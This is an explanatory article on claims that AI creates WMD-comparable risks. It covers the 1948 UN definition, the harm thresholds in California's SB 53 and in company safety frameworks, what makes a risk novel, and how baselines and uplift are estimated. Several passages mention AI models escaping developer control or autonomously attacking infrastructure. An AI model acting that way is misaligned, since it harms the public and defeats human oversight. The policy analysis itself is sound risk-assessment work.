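# Judging claims that AI creates new risks comparable to weapons of mass destruction: novelty and realism

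## Weapons of mass destruction and what is claimed about AI

A weapon of mass destruction (WMD) is a nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapon, or a later weapon of comparable destructive effect. Specialists often call the four named classes CBRN. In the 2020s, AI companies, legislators and security researchers began to warn that artificial intelligence could create dangers on the same scale, either by helping people build such weapons or by doing comparable damage itself. Several companies have since based safety rules on that warning, and California has put a version of it into law. How accurate the warning is depends on biology, engineering and computer security, and on what counts as "comparable", which diplomats have argued about since the 1940s.

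### The 1948 definition and its open end

In 1948 the UN Security Council's Commission for Conventional Armaments had to decide which weapons were outside its remit. It listed atomic explosives, weapons made of radioactive material, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or of the other weapons on the list. *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990), from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, includes the commission's wording.

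The list defines weapons by type, so a nerve agent belongs on it even if it kills one person. The added clause covers future weapons according to their effect, and under its last few words a weapon qualifies if it is as destructive as a chemical weapon, even if it doesn't rival the atomic bomb. Calling something "comparable to a WMD" can therefore be an enormous claim or a fairly modest one, and it is unclear which unless the person making the claim names the weapon.

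The commission also considered a general definition instead of a list. According to Time's *Apocalypse, Up-to-Date*, the American adviser Franklin A. Lindsay wanted to count any invention that could destroy lives and goods "on the scale of a plague, a flood, a famine or an earthquake". That wording could cover a computer program as easily as a bomb. The commission kept its list, which included one speculative entry, radiological weapons. They did not exist in 1948, and in 1990 the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs still knew of nobody producing them. Inclusion among the official WMDs has therefore never proved that a weapon exists or that it kills on a large scale.

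Governments have worried about new types of WMD for half a century. The UN General Assembly (1975) adopted its first resolution on them that December, with a Soviet draft agreement to prohibit them attached. The Assembly has returned to the subject every three years since 1996. In the UN General Assembly's *Prohibition of the development and manufacture of new types of weapons* (2017), member states cited the 1948 definition and asked the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's negotiating forum in Geneva, to watch for new weapons and recommend negotiations on any it identified, but they named no technology. *General Assembly, Adopting 66 First Committee Texts* (United Nations, 2020) records 179 votes for the next version and three against (Israel, Ukraine and the United States). By then the Conference had been deadlocked for two decades, so it was in no position to negotiate about a new WMD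 even if it identified one.

### Four very different classes

The four named classes have little in common beyond their place on the list.

A single nuclear explosion can destroy a city. To build a weapon, a state or group needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which only large industrial plants can produce and which governments guard closely. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, a safety document from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, adds that much of the necessary expertise is classified and that a builder also needs specialised equipment and ballistics. xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, judged for similar reasons that its models did not substantially raise the risk of nuclear or radiological misuse. In its view, strict controls on nuclear material would keep users from acting on anything a chatbot might explain.

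A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material with an ordinary explosive. Hospitals and industry use suitable material, so it is far easier to obtain than the material for a nuclear bomb, and xAI's argument about material controls is therefore weaker here than in the nuclear case. The effects would also be far smaller. Such a device would probably kill few people and leave a contaminated district that is expensive to clean or abandon.

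Chemical weapons poison people according to the dose they receive. The agent does not multiply, so the number of victims depends on how much of it the attacker has and how well it disperses. Many of the starting chemicals have legitimate industrial uses, which complicates control, but the Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspectorate to check compliance.

Biological weapons are living organisms, viruses or the toxins that organisms make. A contagious pathogen reproduces in its victims, so a tiny quantity could in principle start an epidemic that no longer depends on anything the attacker does. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's other set of safety rules, it estimates that a new agent as dangerous as those in the top US bioterrorism category could cause millions of deaths, with few defences available to society. For that reason OpenAI puts its biological tests ahead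 of its chemical ones. The laboratory equipment is mostly the ordinary equipment of biology, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. (Not every biological weapon is contagious. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, and an anthrax attack is closer to a chemical one in how its casualties grow.)

This explains why so much of the argument about AI concerns biology. An engineered epidemic could kill nearly as many people as a nuclear explosion, or more, and creating one requires no ingredient as scarce as plutonium. If a lack of knowledge and skill is what holds attackers back, an AI that supplies both matters more for biological weapons than for any others on the list.

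### How much harm counts as catastrophic

Companies and legislators have mostly given up on the word "comparable" and written numbers instead. The numbers do not agree.

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI set this threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

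xAI has changed its position twice. In August 2025 xAI (2025) concentrated on requests that carried a risk of more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from WMDs or from cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. People still quote that figure, but the company's December framework replaced it with California's definition, and xAI (2026) gives no figure for casualties or dollars in the framework that took effect in June.

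| Source | People harmed | Money | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | State law |
| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 dead | Over $1 billion | Replaced in December 2025 |
| xAI, June 2026 | No figure | No figure | xAI's later framework |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | In use in September 2026; under revision |
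| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 dead | $1 billion | Written to comply with the law |

Suppose someone releases a nerve agent in a station, killing 20 people and seriously injuring 40. The attack would be a catastrophe under California's definition, which counts deaths and serious injuries together. It would fall short of xAI's old figure and far short of what OpenAI calls severe harm. Because of a small difference in wording, it would also miss the figure in OpenAI's second document, which covers only deaths, although that document also adopts California's definition by reference.

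A cyberattack that closed several ports and destroyed $5 billion of property would cause five times the damage California's dollar threshold requires, but no more than one-fortieth of what OpenAI's requires. California's definition also covers only certain conduct: expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human supervision, and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. If a human hacker directed the model throughout the attack on the ports, the damage might not count under California's definition.

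Harm can also accumulate through many small incidents. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use a rough figure of $500 billion a year for the worldwide cost of cybercrime, but caution that such an annual total isn't directly comparable to a law that counts damage from a single incident. If AI added $200 billion a year in petty thefts, the total would reach OpenAI's figure even though no single theft came close to California's.

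None of these numbers comes from a theory of what counts as a weapon of mass destruction. The figure in SB 53 was 100 people when the California Assembly analysed an earlier version of the bill, and legislators later cut it to 50. Other thresholds contain no number. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce, refers to additional expected harm at "severe scale". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published rules of twelve companies. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because the thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable".

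It helps to establish the numerical threshold for harm before arguing about a claim. Fifty serious injuries are a grave matter and a reasonable trigger for a reporting law, but the toll of the atomic bomb at Hiroshima was about a thousand times larger. Evidence that AI could contribute to a catastrophe in California's sense is therefore not yet evidence that it could do as much harm as a nuclear weapon. An epidemic with a million deaths exceeds every figure in the table, so the choice of definition doesn't matter in that case.

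### The kinds of AI involved

"AI" in these claims can mean at least three kinds of system, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the others.

General language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, learn from huge amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. The worry is that they could act as an expert adviser to someone trying to build a weapon of mass destruction, explaining a method, filling gaps in a plan and working out why an experiment failed. Companies train their models to refuse such requests and run filters over conversations. These protections are much weaker for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because users can retrain them to remove the safeguards.

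An agent is a language model with tools and permission to use them. It can search, write and run programs, check the results and try again for hours or days, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text for a person to act on. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its Astra model, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the higher of its two capability thresholds. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was already revising the rules that contain this threshold. The old assumption that AI supplies information and humans act on it no longer holds for anything a person can do through a computer,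 because agents can act too.

Biological design tools are AI models that learn from biological data, such as the sequences of proteins and genomes, and predict or design new ones. Most cannot hold a conversation, and they serve people who already know what they want to make. Their output is a sequence or a structure in a file. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that these designs are digital predictions that harm nobody until someone physically produces them. An AI agent can also operate a design tool for a user who would not know how to.

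### Three forms of the claim

The most common version of the claim is that AI will let more people make weapons that already exist. For example, someone with some scientific training but no experience of weapons could get enough help to produce a known pathogen or nerve agent. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry describes almost exactly this case. A model reaches the threshold if it can give "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, meaningful help that enables them to create known threats. Because more people could then use these weapons, OpenAI expects attacks by terrorists and other non-state groups to become more likely and more frequent.

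A different claim is that AI will help experts make weapons that nobody has made before. The user might be a professional virologist or a state laboratory, and the fear is that they will make a pathogen or poison that is worse than the known ones or that existing defences would miss. This is half of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. The other half is a model that, when connected to laboratory equipment, can produce a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. That half fits neither claim neatly, because the threat could be an old one and the user would need hardly any skill.

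Finally, some people argue that AI is itself the weapon. They have in mind AI agents that attack power grids or hospitals through their computers, swarms of drones that select their own targets, or a system that escapes human control and does harm that nobody asked for. None of these is on the 1948 list, so this claim depends entirely on the clause about comparable effect, and its defenders have to show that the destruction would be comparable. The other two claims need almost no separate argument on this point because they end in a pathogen or a poison. This claim is also the hardest of the three to define. xAI, which tests its models for such dangers, calls exact scenarios for loss of control "speculative and difficult to precisely specify".

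Much confusion comes from using evidence for one of these claims to support another. An experiment in which students do better at laboratory tasks with a chatbot provides evidence about the spread of known weapons but almost none about new ones. A design tool that produces an unfamiliar toxin provides little evidence about what an untrained person could make in a garage. For policy, CSET similarly recommends assessing each combination of user, tool and scenario separately, because a safeguard that stops one may do nothing against another.

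Whichever form the claim takes, it has to show that the risk is both new and realistic. CSET points out that biological harm is already possible without AI, even for non-experts, and warns that a narrow focus on AI could draw attention away from older gaps in biosecurity. If AI merely enlarges an existing danger, closing those gaps may do more good than restricting models. A risk is realistic if an identifiable person or system could get from a model's output to mass casualties through steps that can each succeed in practice. Novelty and realism are among the five criteria OpenAI requires a risk to meet before tracking it closely. A risk can meet one without the other. An AI-designed pathogen that no laboratory can build would be new but unrealistic. A terrorist could realistically use a chatbot to look up a poison, but that risk is hardly new if a library book already describes the poison.

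## What makes a risk new rather than an old one enlarged

In February 2018, almost five years before ChatGPT's release, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* distinguished new risks from enlarged old ones. Brundage, Avin and colleagues studied how criminals, terrorists and governments might exploit AI, and they expected it to change the threats people face in three ways.

Brundage and colleagues expected AI to change threats in three ways. Existing threats would expand, because AI can do work that used to take human labour and skill. Attacks would become cheaper, so more people could carry them out, more often and against more targets. One example was the fraudulent email tailored to a single victim, which takes a person some research but which a program can produce with almost no human effort. Other threats would be new, either because the task was impractical for people (nobody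 can steer a large swarm of drones by hand) or because the target was itself an AI system that an attacker could fool. Finally, the typical attack would become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace.

That last change is easy to overlook, and it shows why new risks are hard to distinguish from old ones. Suppose most attacks used to be crude and traceable, and most are now precise and anonymous. Each may be a known kind of attack, but police work that depends on tracing the attacker now fails in most cases.

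Brundage and colleagues described threats in general. They did not offer a test for whether a particular model is too dangerous to release, and AI developers later had to write their own.

### How Meta and OpenAI define a new risk

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) used the strictest wording. It placed a model at the highest risk level only if the model would "uniquely" enable someone to carry out a scenario that could end in catastrophe. A model that helped significantly, but didn't make the scenario possible, was placed one level lower. A model doesn't uniquely enable a scenario if a textbook, a hired chemist or a rival company's chatbot would do just as well. Taken literally, the wording would therefore exclude both models once two companies had equally capable ones, although the public would be in no less danger than when there was only one.

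OpenAI acknowledges Meta's framework as a partial source for its own criteria, which followed in April 2025. It tracks an AI capability most closely if the resulting risk meets five conditions:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable chain of causes by which frontier AI leads to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: at least one plausible threat model (an account of who does what, with which help, to cause which harm) ends in what OpenAI calls severe harm, such as thousands of deaths.
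- Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost" using existing tools, for example those of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it.

A risk has to meet all five criteria, so a capability can be left off the list for reasons unrelated to novelty. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons off the list in April 2025, partly because nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside classified settings. It also removed political persuasion, because it did not think persuasion fitted the definition of severe harm. It added AI that speeds up AI research, which is perhaps the purest example of a net new risk, since a runaway acceleration of AI progress could not happen without AI.

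The "net new" test is broader than it sounds. The conditions about scale, actor and cost are joined by "or", so a risk needs to meet only one of them, and there is no minimum size of change. An attack that becomes 10% cheaper strictly qualifies, because nobody could previously achieve that outcome for that cost. Nearly any useful technology would pass, so OpenAI relies mostly on the severity condition, and on the thresholds it applies afterwards, to exclude risks.

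Those two thresholds are High and Critical. A model reaches High if its capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". It reaches Critical if there is a real chance that its capabilities open up a "qualitatively new threat vector", a way of causing severe harm that nobody has seen before. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a summary for the public, draws the same contrast between amplifying existing pathways to harm and introducing unprecedented ones.

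A risk must be net new to get on the list, and a High model only increases risks that already exist. These statements are consistent because "net new" describes the outcome, including who brings it about, while "existing" describes the route. If a student makes a known pathogen with a chatbot's help, the outcome is new for a student, but trained virologists could have taken the same route years ago.

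Whether a threat has a precedent can determine whether a company goes on training a model, because the two labels carry different requirements. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them during development. Under the April 2025 rules, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

OpenAI announced a revision of its safety rules on August 18, 2026 because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* covers how the company contains, tests and monitors its models. The company does not appear to have published the rewritten rules by early December, so the April 2025 definitions are probably still the latest public ones.

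### Anthropic's line between known and novel weapons

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, separates risks by whether the weapon itself is new. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, has one threshold for "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons and another for "novel" ones. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a safety report that accompanied their release in September, labels these thresholds CB-1 and CB-2.

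A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and use it.

CB-2 is about expertise that very few people have. Anthropic asks its evaluators, in effect, to imagine a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, but no AI better than the best of 2023. The team could develop a novel weapon capable of causing an event at least comparable to COVID-19 only by recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for that specialist from the design of the agent to its release.

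Anthropic adopted this version in May 2026. The earlier version, in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, required a model to give significant help towards weapons whose damage could go "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The new version lowers the bar for severity and replaces a vague amount of help with a specific kind. The new wording should be easier to test. It also makes the threshold partly about the attacker, because a team that can make a new weapon without hiring a world-leading specialist is a new kind of attacker.

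In February, Anthropic's concern about "novel" weapons was with agents that someone had deliberately engineered to be more damaging than anything comparable on record, including natural pandemics. That would cover a known pathogen that someone had made much worse, but not an unfamiliar poison of ordinary strength.

The companies therefore use similar words for different things. The student with the known pathogen is a net new risk in OpenAI's terms but a non-novel one in Anthropic's. A risk that OpenAI calls net new may involve a weapon that is a hundred years old. The number of people able to make known weapons may also have risen sharply even when Anthropic reports that a model falls short of the novel threshold.

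High matches CB-1 fairly well, but Critical differs from CB-2 because it also includes a model that makes an already regulated pathogen without human help. In that case, only the manner of production is new.

Another difficulty is that models' abilities grow gradually, while the thresholds are separate steps. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic introduced protective measures for both levels with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although it judged that the model had met only CB-1. The post proposes intermediate warning levels based on how much a model helps with the steps where attackers usually fail. That seems sensible, because a model that replaces half of what the rare specialist knows has already changed the risk, whether or not it has crossed a threshold.

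### The ways in which a risk can be new

Much of this disagreement disappears once people specify what they claim is new. At least seven things could be, and the two companies' terms cover some more fully than others.

| What is new | Example | Net new (OpenAI)? | Novel, CB-2 (Anthropic)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | An engineered pathogen worse than any natural one | Yes, if making it required frontier AI | Yes, if the model replaces scarce experts and the harm could match COVID-19 |
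| Actor | A student makes a known nerve agent | Yes | No; CB-1 at most |
| Scale | One group mounts attacks that used to take a thousand people | Yes | No |
| Cost | A known attack costs $100,000 instead of $10 million | Yes | No |
| Speed | Preparation takes weeks instead of years | Not mentioned, but the wording leaves room for it | No |
| Ability to defeat defences | Existing vaccines fail against an altered pathogen | Yes, if this puts a larger outcome within reach | Only if the altered agent passes the CB-2 test |
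| Absence of human intent | An AI agent shuts down a power grid that nobody told it to attack | Probably, with the AI as the actor | No; Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned AI |

These often occur together. A cheaper attack is usually open to more people, and a faster one can be repeated more often. They are still worth separating because each calls for a different response. If the actors are new, it may help to control who gets access to a model or to laboratory supplies. If a pathogen can defeat existing vaccines, controlling access to known pathogens is of limited use, and the urgent need is for new vaccines.

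An attacker's speed matters mainly relative to the defenders' speed. An attacker who needs two years to prepare gives the police two years to notice. Software companies can often repair a flaw within days of learning about it. That is fast enough if attackers take weeks to exploit the flaw but too slow if they take an hour, even if their code is identical to that of an attack from ten years ago.

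Harm without human intent is not new in itself. Chemical plants have exploded and reactors have melted down without anyone wanting them to. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sorts AI risks by seven characteristics, including whether anyone intended the harm, whether it came from a system's competence or its failure, and whether a human or an AI caused it. Chin classes the misuse of AI for CBRN weapons as intentional, competent and human, all of which were also true of chemical warfare in 1915. The classification therefore can't establish novelty on its own, but it helps locate it. Unintended harm is familiar when something breaks, but much less familiar when a system works well, pursues a goal through many steps and gets around obstacles.

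Some existing defences would have little effect on harm that a misaligned AI model causes by itself. Deterrence depends on an enemy who fears punishment, and criminal investigators usually look for someone with a motive. OpenAI therefore plans separate safeguards for malicious users and for misaligned models.

### Three imagined cases

An AI system might design a toxin unlike any known poison and exactly as deadly as the nerve agent sarin. The weapon would clearly be new, but it probably wouldn't meet CB-2, because nobody expects a sarin attack to do as much damage as COVID-19. OpenAI's test applies to the outcome "as described", so whether the weapon is net new depends on the description. "An attack with this toxin" was impossible before, but "an attack that kills two hundred people, by a group that could already make sarin" was already possible. The second description is better for judging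 danger, because a narrow enough description can make any attack unprecedented without changing the harm it does.

However, if a new toxin is exactly as deadly as sarin in a laboratory, the same dose could still kill more people in a real city. Doctors have antidotes for sarin, and emergency services have equipment to detect it. If neither works on the new toxin, more people will die, and the risk is new in a way that matters because the unfamiliar molecule has made a defence fail.

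Suppose a thousand people have the skill to make a known pathogen, and AI raises that number to a million. Brundage and colleagues would call this the expansion of an existing threat, and Anthropic would call the weapon non-novel. The change could still be enormous. Suppose, for illustration, that each capable person has a one in ten million chance per year of carrying out an attack. The expected rate would then rise from one attack every ten thousand years to one every ten years.

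The calculation assumes that the newcomers are as likely to attack, and to succeed, as the original thousand. That may be wrong, since most of them would be less skilled. But the original thousand mostly work in institutions where colleagues would notice odd behaviour and employers can vet them. Nobody can vet a million people scattered around the world in the same way. So enlarging the group might also defeat a defence that depended on the group being small.

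The last case is an old attack whose cost falls from $10 million to $100,000. It is net new by OpenAI's wording, but Anthropic would not call it novel. Neither label is much of a guide to the danger, which depends on whether money was the obstacle. A government could already afford the attack. A small extremist group probably could not, so the lower cost makes the attack possible for that group. But if the attack also needs plutonium and the savings are all in design work, the group still lacks the material to build a weapon.

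The price cut could also let a government with $10 million pay for a hundred attacks where it once paid for one. Defences such as a national stock of antidotes can cope with a single emergency but might run out if there were many. In this case the actor and the weapon are both old, and the risk is new only in scale.

### Whether novelty should decide priority

New risks deserve special attention because existing defenses, such as vaccines, detectors and lists of controlled materials, were designed for known threats. In its Critical entry for cyberattack, OpenAI judges that novel operations generally pose the most serious threat because they are unpredictable and scarce. The company also accepts that a net new risk may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. Waiting for evidence from real attacks is reasonable when each attack does little damage, but it is a terrible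 policy when one could start a pandemic.

Historical records also become less useful. Anthropic gives lower priority to types of attack that have been rare or relatively harmless in the past, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern. Terrorist attacks with chemical and biological weapons have been rare and caused limited casualties, but few people were able to make such weapons. If a million people acquire the ability, the record will cover a different population from the one that could now attack. This applies to new actors as much as to new weapons, so it is a reason to prefer a broad definition of novelty, like OpenAI's, over one that starts from the weapon.

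The objection is that people should rank risks by expected harm, which is probability multiplied by damage, whether or not the risk is new. Suppose AI raises the yearly chance of a familiar kind of attack that kills a million people from 1% to 2%. That adds 10,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose it also creates a 0.01% yearly chance of an unprecedented attack that kills 20 million, which adds 2,000. The familiar attack adds five times as many expected deaths, but a scheme that reserves its strictest rules for unprecedented threats would prioritize the new one.

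Anthropic ranks threats mostly by its first criterion, a combination of high potential damage and high likelihood, and it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage. A separate criterion is that AI clearly plays a role in creating additional risk, which can be true of an old risk that AI enlarges. The company therefore argues that even a fairly modest increase in the danger from known biological weapons should be a high priority.

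The objection is right about what priority should depend on, but it understates how much novelty affects the estimate itself. No record of past attacks supports the figure of one in ten thousand for the unprecedented attack. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this estimate is badly wrong and the true figure is one in a hundred. The expected toll then rises from 2,000 deaths a year to 21,800, and the new risk overtakes the old one. This increase includes no extra weight for novelty itself. It arises because the lack of a record widens the range of possible answers, and the worst part of that range accounts for most of the expected harm.

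The same arithmetic can be abused. Anyone can imagine a catastrophe, give it a 10% chance of being more likely than it looks, and move it to the top of the list, though no record supports that 10% either. This is the best argument for OpenAI's other conditions, especially the requirement that someone identify a causal path to the harm. Uncertainty should raise a new risk's priority only after the people warning about it have described how it would happen.

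In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones low "but with substantial uncertainty". Novel weapons got the worse rating even though they required a longer series of unlikely events, which is an example of how uncertainty counts in judging a risk. The two ratings aren't a pure comparison, however, because Anthropic had filters to block help with known weapons but had not yet extended them to all the uses of its models that might contribute to a novel one.

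That gap exists because it is easier to block help with known weapons than with new ones, even if their expected harm is equal. A company can list the agents and techniques used in known weapons and train its filters on them, but it can't do this for weapons that don't exist yet. To block every contribution to a novel pathogen, it would have to restrict a good deal of ordinary advanced biology, including work on treatments. Anthropic was not sure that this risk could be made very low without doing society more harm than good.

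## Compared with what: baselines, marginal risk and uplift

Every claim that AI adds to a risk compares what an attacker could do with the AI system to what the same attacker could do without it, which is the baseline. Nobody can observe both situations, so at least one has to come from an experiment, an estimate or a guess. People who agree about what a model can do often disagree about its danger because they assume different baselines.

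Marginal risk is the risk that a system adds over a stated baseline. Absolute risk is the total risk, from all causes, that exists with the system in the world. Uplift is how much more a person can do with AI than the same kind of person can do without it. A model can provide a lot of uplift but add little risk, for example if almost nobody who wants to cause harm uses it.

### The marginal-risk framework

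A careful method for making the comparison came out of the argument about open-weight models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, noticed that researchers could reach opposite conclusions without disagreeing about any fact. An open language model can give accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic, which sounds alarming. The same information is on the public internet, which sounds reassuring. (Some of the authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.)

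Their framework borrows from threat modelling in computer security and has six steps:

1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse, describes how someone would carry it out, and says who the attackers are and what resources they have. A lone hacker and a state agency work differently.
2. Establish the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm already happens, or could happen, without the models.
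3. Establish the existing defences. These can be technical, such as spam filters, or legal.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. A model may only duplicate what Wikipedia offers, or run into a defence that already works. It may also make something newly possible, or produce so much harmful material that the police can't keep up.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt, including by using AI themselves.
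6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve and how quickly attackers will adopt them.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to two cases. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for security flaws in software, because attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could run the same tools first, and the team knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open model. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open models let people with no skill produce them. There were already victims, and nobody could recall the models because they could run on a phone.

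The verdict on security flaws may no longer hold. It depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. The second assumption now looks weak, because OpenAI's Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws without step-by-step guidance. Astra isn't an open-weight model, though, so it doesn't directly refute the verdict. Estimates of marginal risk should include the date they were made, because they can become outdated as models improve.

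Kapoor and colleagues also applied the steps to seven published studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. It just doesn't demonstrate, on its own, that open models add risk. But a failure to demonstrate added risk is not evidence that there is none, and a company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back when better evidence arrives. The framework doesn't settle who has the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

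### Four possible baselines

The framework allows for several baselines, including hypothetical ones, and the choice can change the answer completely. Suppose a biology student with a new AI model has a 10% chance of completing a difficult laboratory task. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Baseline | Chance of completing the task | With the new model, the student is |
|---|---|---|
| The tools of 2021 | 2% | 5 times as likely to succeed |
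| Today's internet, without chatbots | 4% | 2.5 times as likely |
| A rival company's model | 9% | 1.1 times as likely |
| A human expert for hire | 50% | One-fifth as likely |

All four comparisons describe the same student and model. A critic could quote the first row and the company the third, and both would be right.

OpenAI uses the first baseline for its "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, which depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. ChatGPT came out the following year, so the comparison includes nearly everything that chatbots have contributed. It is hard to test because researchers can't recreate the internet of 2021 for a control group. Laboratory equipment and published methods have also improved since then, and a fixed date can make those improvements look like an effect of AI. The choice of year is somewhat arbitrary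 too. OpenAI measures AI's effect on its own researchers against 2024, while Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses 2023.

Today's internet is the easiest baseline to test, because experimenters can give the control group a web browser. But search engines now answer many questions with AI, so the control group may get AI help without asking for it.

A company deciding whether to release a model has good reason to compare it with rival models, because withholding it may achieve little if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. But this baseline can make a large effect look small. In an Anthropic trial, people planning how to acquire a bioweapon scored 63% on average with Claude Opus 4, 42% with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 and 25% with only the internet. The Opus 4 group therefore scored about two and a half times as high as the internet-only group, but only one and a half times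 as high as the Sonnet 4 group. A fair comparison must also account for safeguards, since a rival model that reliably refuses to help is not much of an alternative.

The last row of the table, where AI looks least impressive, is misleading because it assumes that the attacker can get a human expert to help. An expert can refuse, ask for more money than the attacker has, or call the police. If only one group in a hundred could find a willing expert, the chance of success by that route would be 0.5%, not 50%, and the model's 10% would be twenty times as high. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons depends on this sort of scarcity.

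People who agree on a baseline may still struggle to measure it. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) attributes this to uncertain biological data, differences between places and environments, and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down.

The right baseline depends on the decision. A government that wants to know whether AI has made attacks easier should compare the present with a world without frontier AI. Rival models are a sensible baseline for a company that wants to know what difference its own release would make. That release may add little to the risk from rival models even if frontier AI as a whole has made attacks much easier.

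### Calculating expected harm

A simple formula shows which parts of a risk AI might change:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success per attempt × harm per success

As an invented example, if there are 10 attempts a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and a success kills 100,000 people, the expected harm is 1,000 deaths a year. This is a long-run average. An attack would succeed about once a century, and in most years nobody would die.

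If AI triples the chance of success, the expected harm rises to 3,000 deaths a year, or 6,000 if the number of attempts also doubles.

A ratio alone doesn't show how much an increase in risk matters. Tripling the yearly chance of an event that would kill a million people adds 2,000 expected deaths a year if the original chance was one in a thousand, but only two if it was one in a million. If a risk already causes 50,000 deaths a year, a rise of only 10% adds 5,000. Anyone who reports that AI "triples" a risk should also estimate its original size.

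The doubling of attempts is separate from uplift, and an ordinary uplift experiment can't detect it. Experimenters recruit people, give them a task and measure how well they do. They learn about the chance of success (itself the product of many steps), but not how many people elsewhere would decide to try. Batalis's *AI and Biorisk*, a CSET analysis of the tools available in autumn 2023, suggests that the mere belief that chatbots make bioweapons easier to build could attract people who had thought such weapons were out of reach. With the figures above, a chatbot that gave no real help but doubled the number of attempts would raise the expected harm to 2,000 deaths a year, even though an uplift experiment would correctly find that it had no effect on performance.

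The figure of 6,000 is based on the assumption that newcomers are as capable as the people who were already trying. If the ten newcomers instead each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, even with AI, they add only 100 expected deaths, bringing the total to 3,100.

What the newcomers would otherwise have done also matters, a point Anthropic raises when it considers how much of an attack's damage to attribute to AI. On these figures, each newcomer causes ten expected deaths. If each would otherwise have killed 20 people with guns or bombs, a chatbot that led them to attempt a biological attack instead would reduce the expected death toll. If their chance of success were 1 in 1,000, each would cause 100 expected deaths, and the chatbot would increase the toll.

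*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the nonprofit research group GovAI, estimates real values for a more detailed version of this formula. In a scenario where AI substantially helps people with laboratory work and attack planning, the number who could engineer a virus rises about elevenfold, but the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises only about sevenfold. The chance rises less than the number of capable people partly because Righetti expects most of the newly capable people to be much less likely to try than biologists with PhDs.

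### Novices and experts

AI may change different parts of the formula for different users. The many novices have almost no chance of success without help, so AI could multiply that chance many times over and also lead more of them to try. There are few experts, and some could already make a known weapon. If a team would already succeed nine times in ten, AI can improve its chances by at most a ninth.

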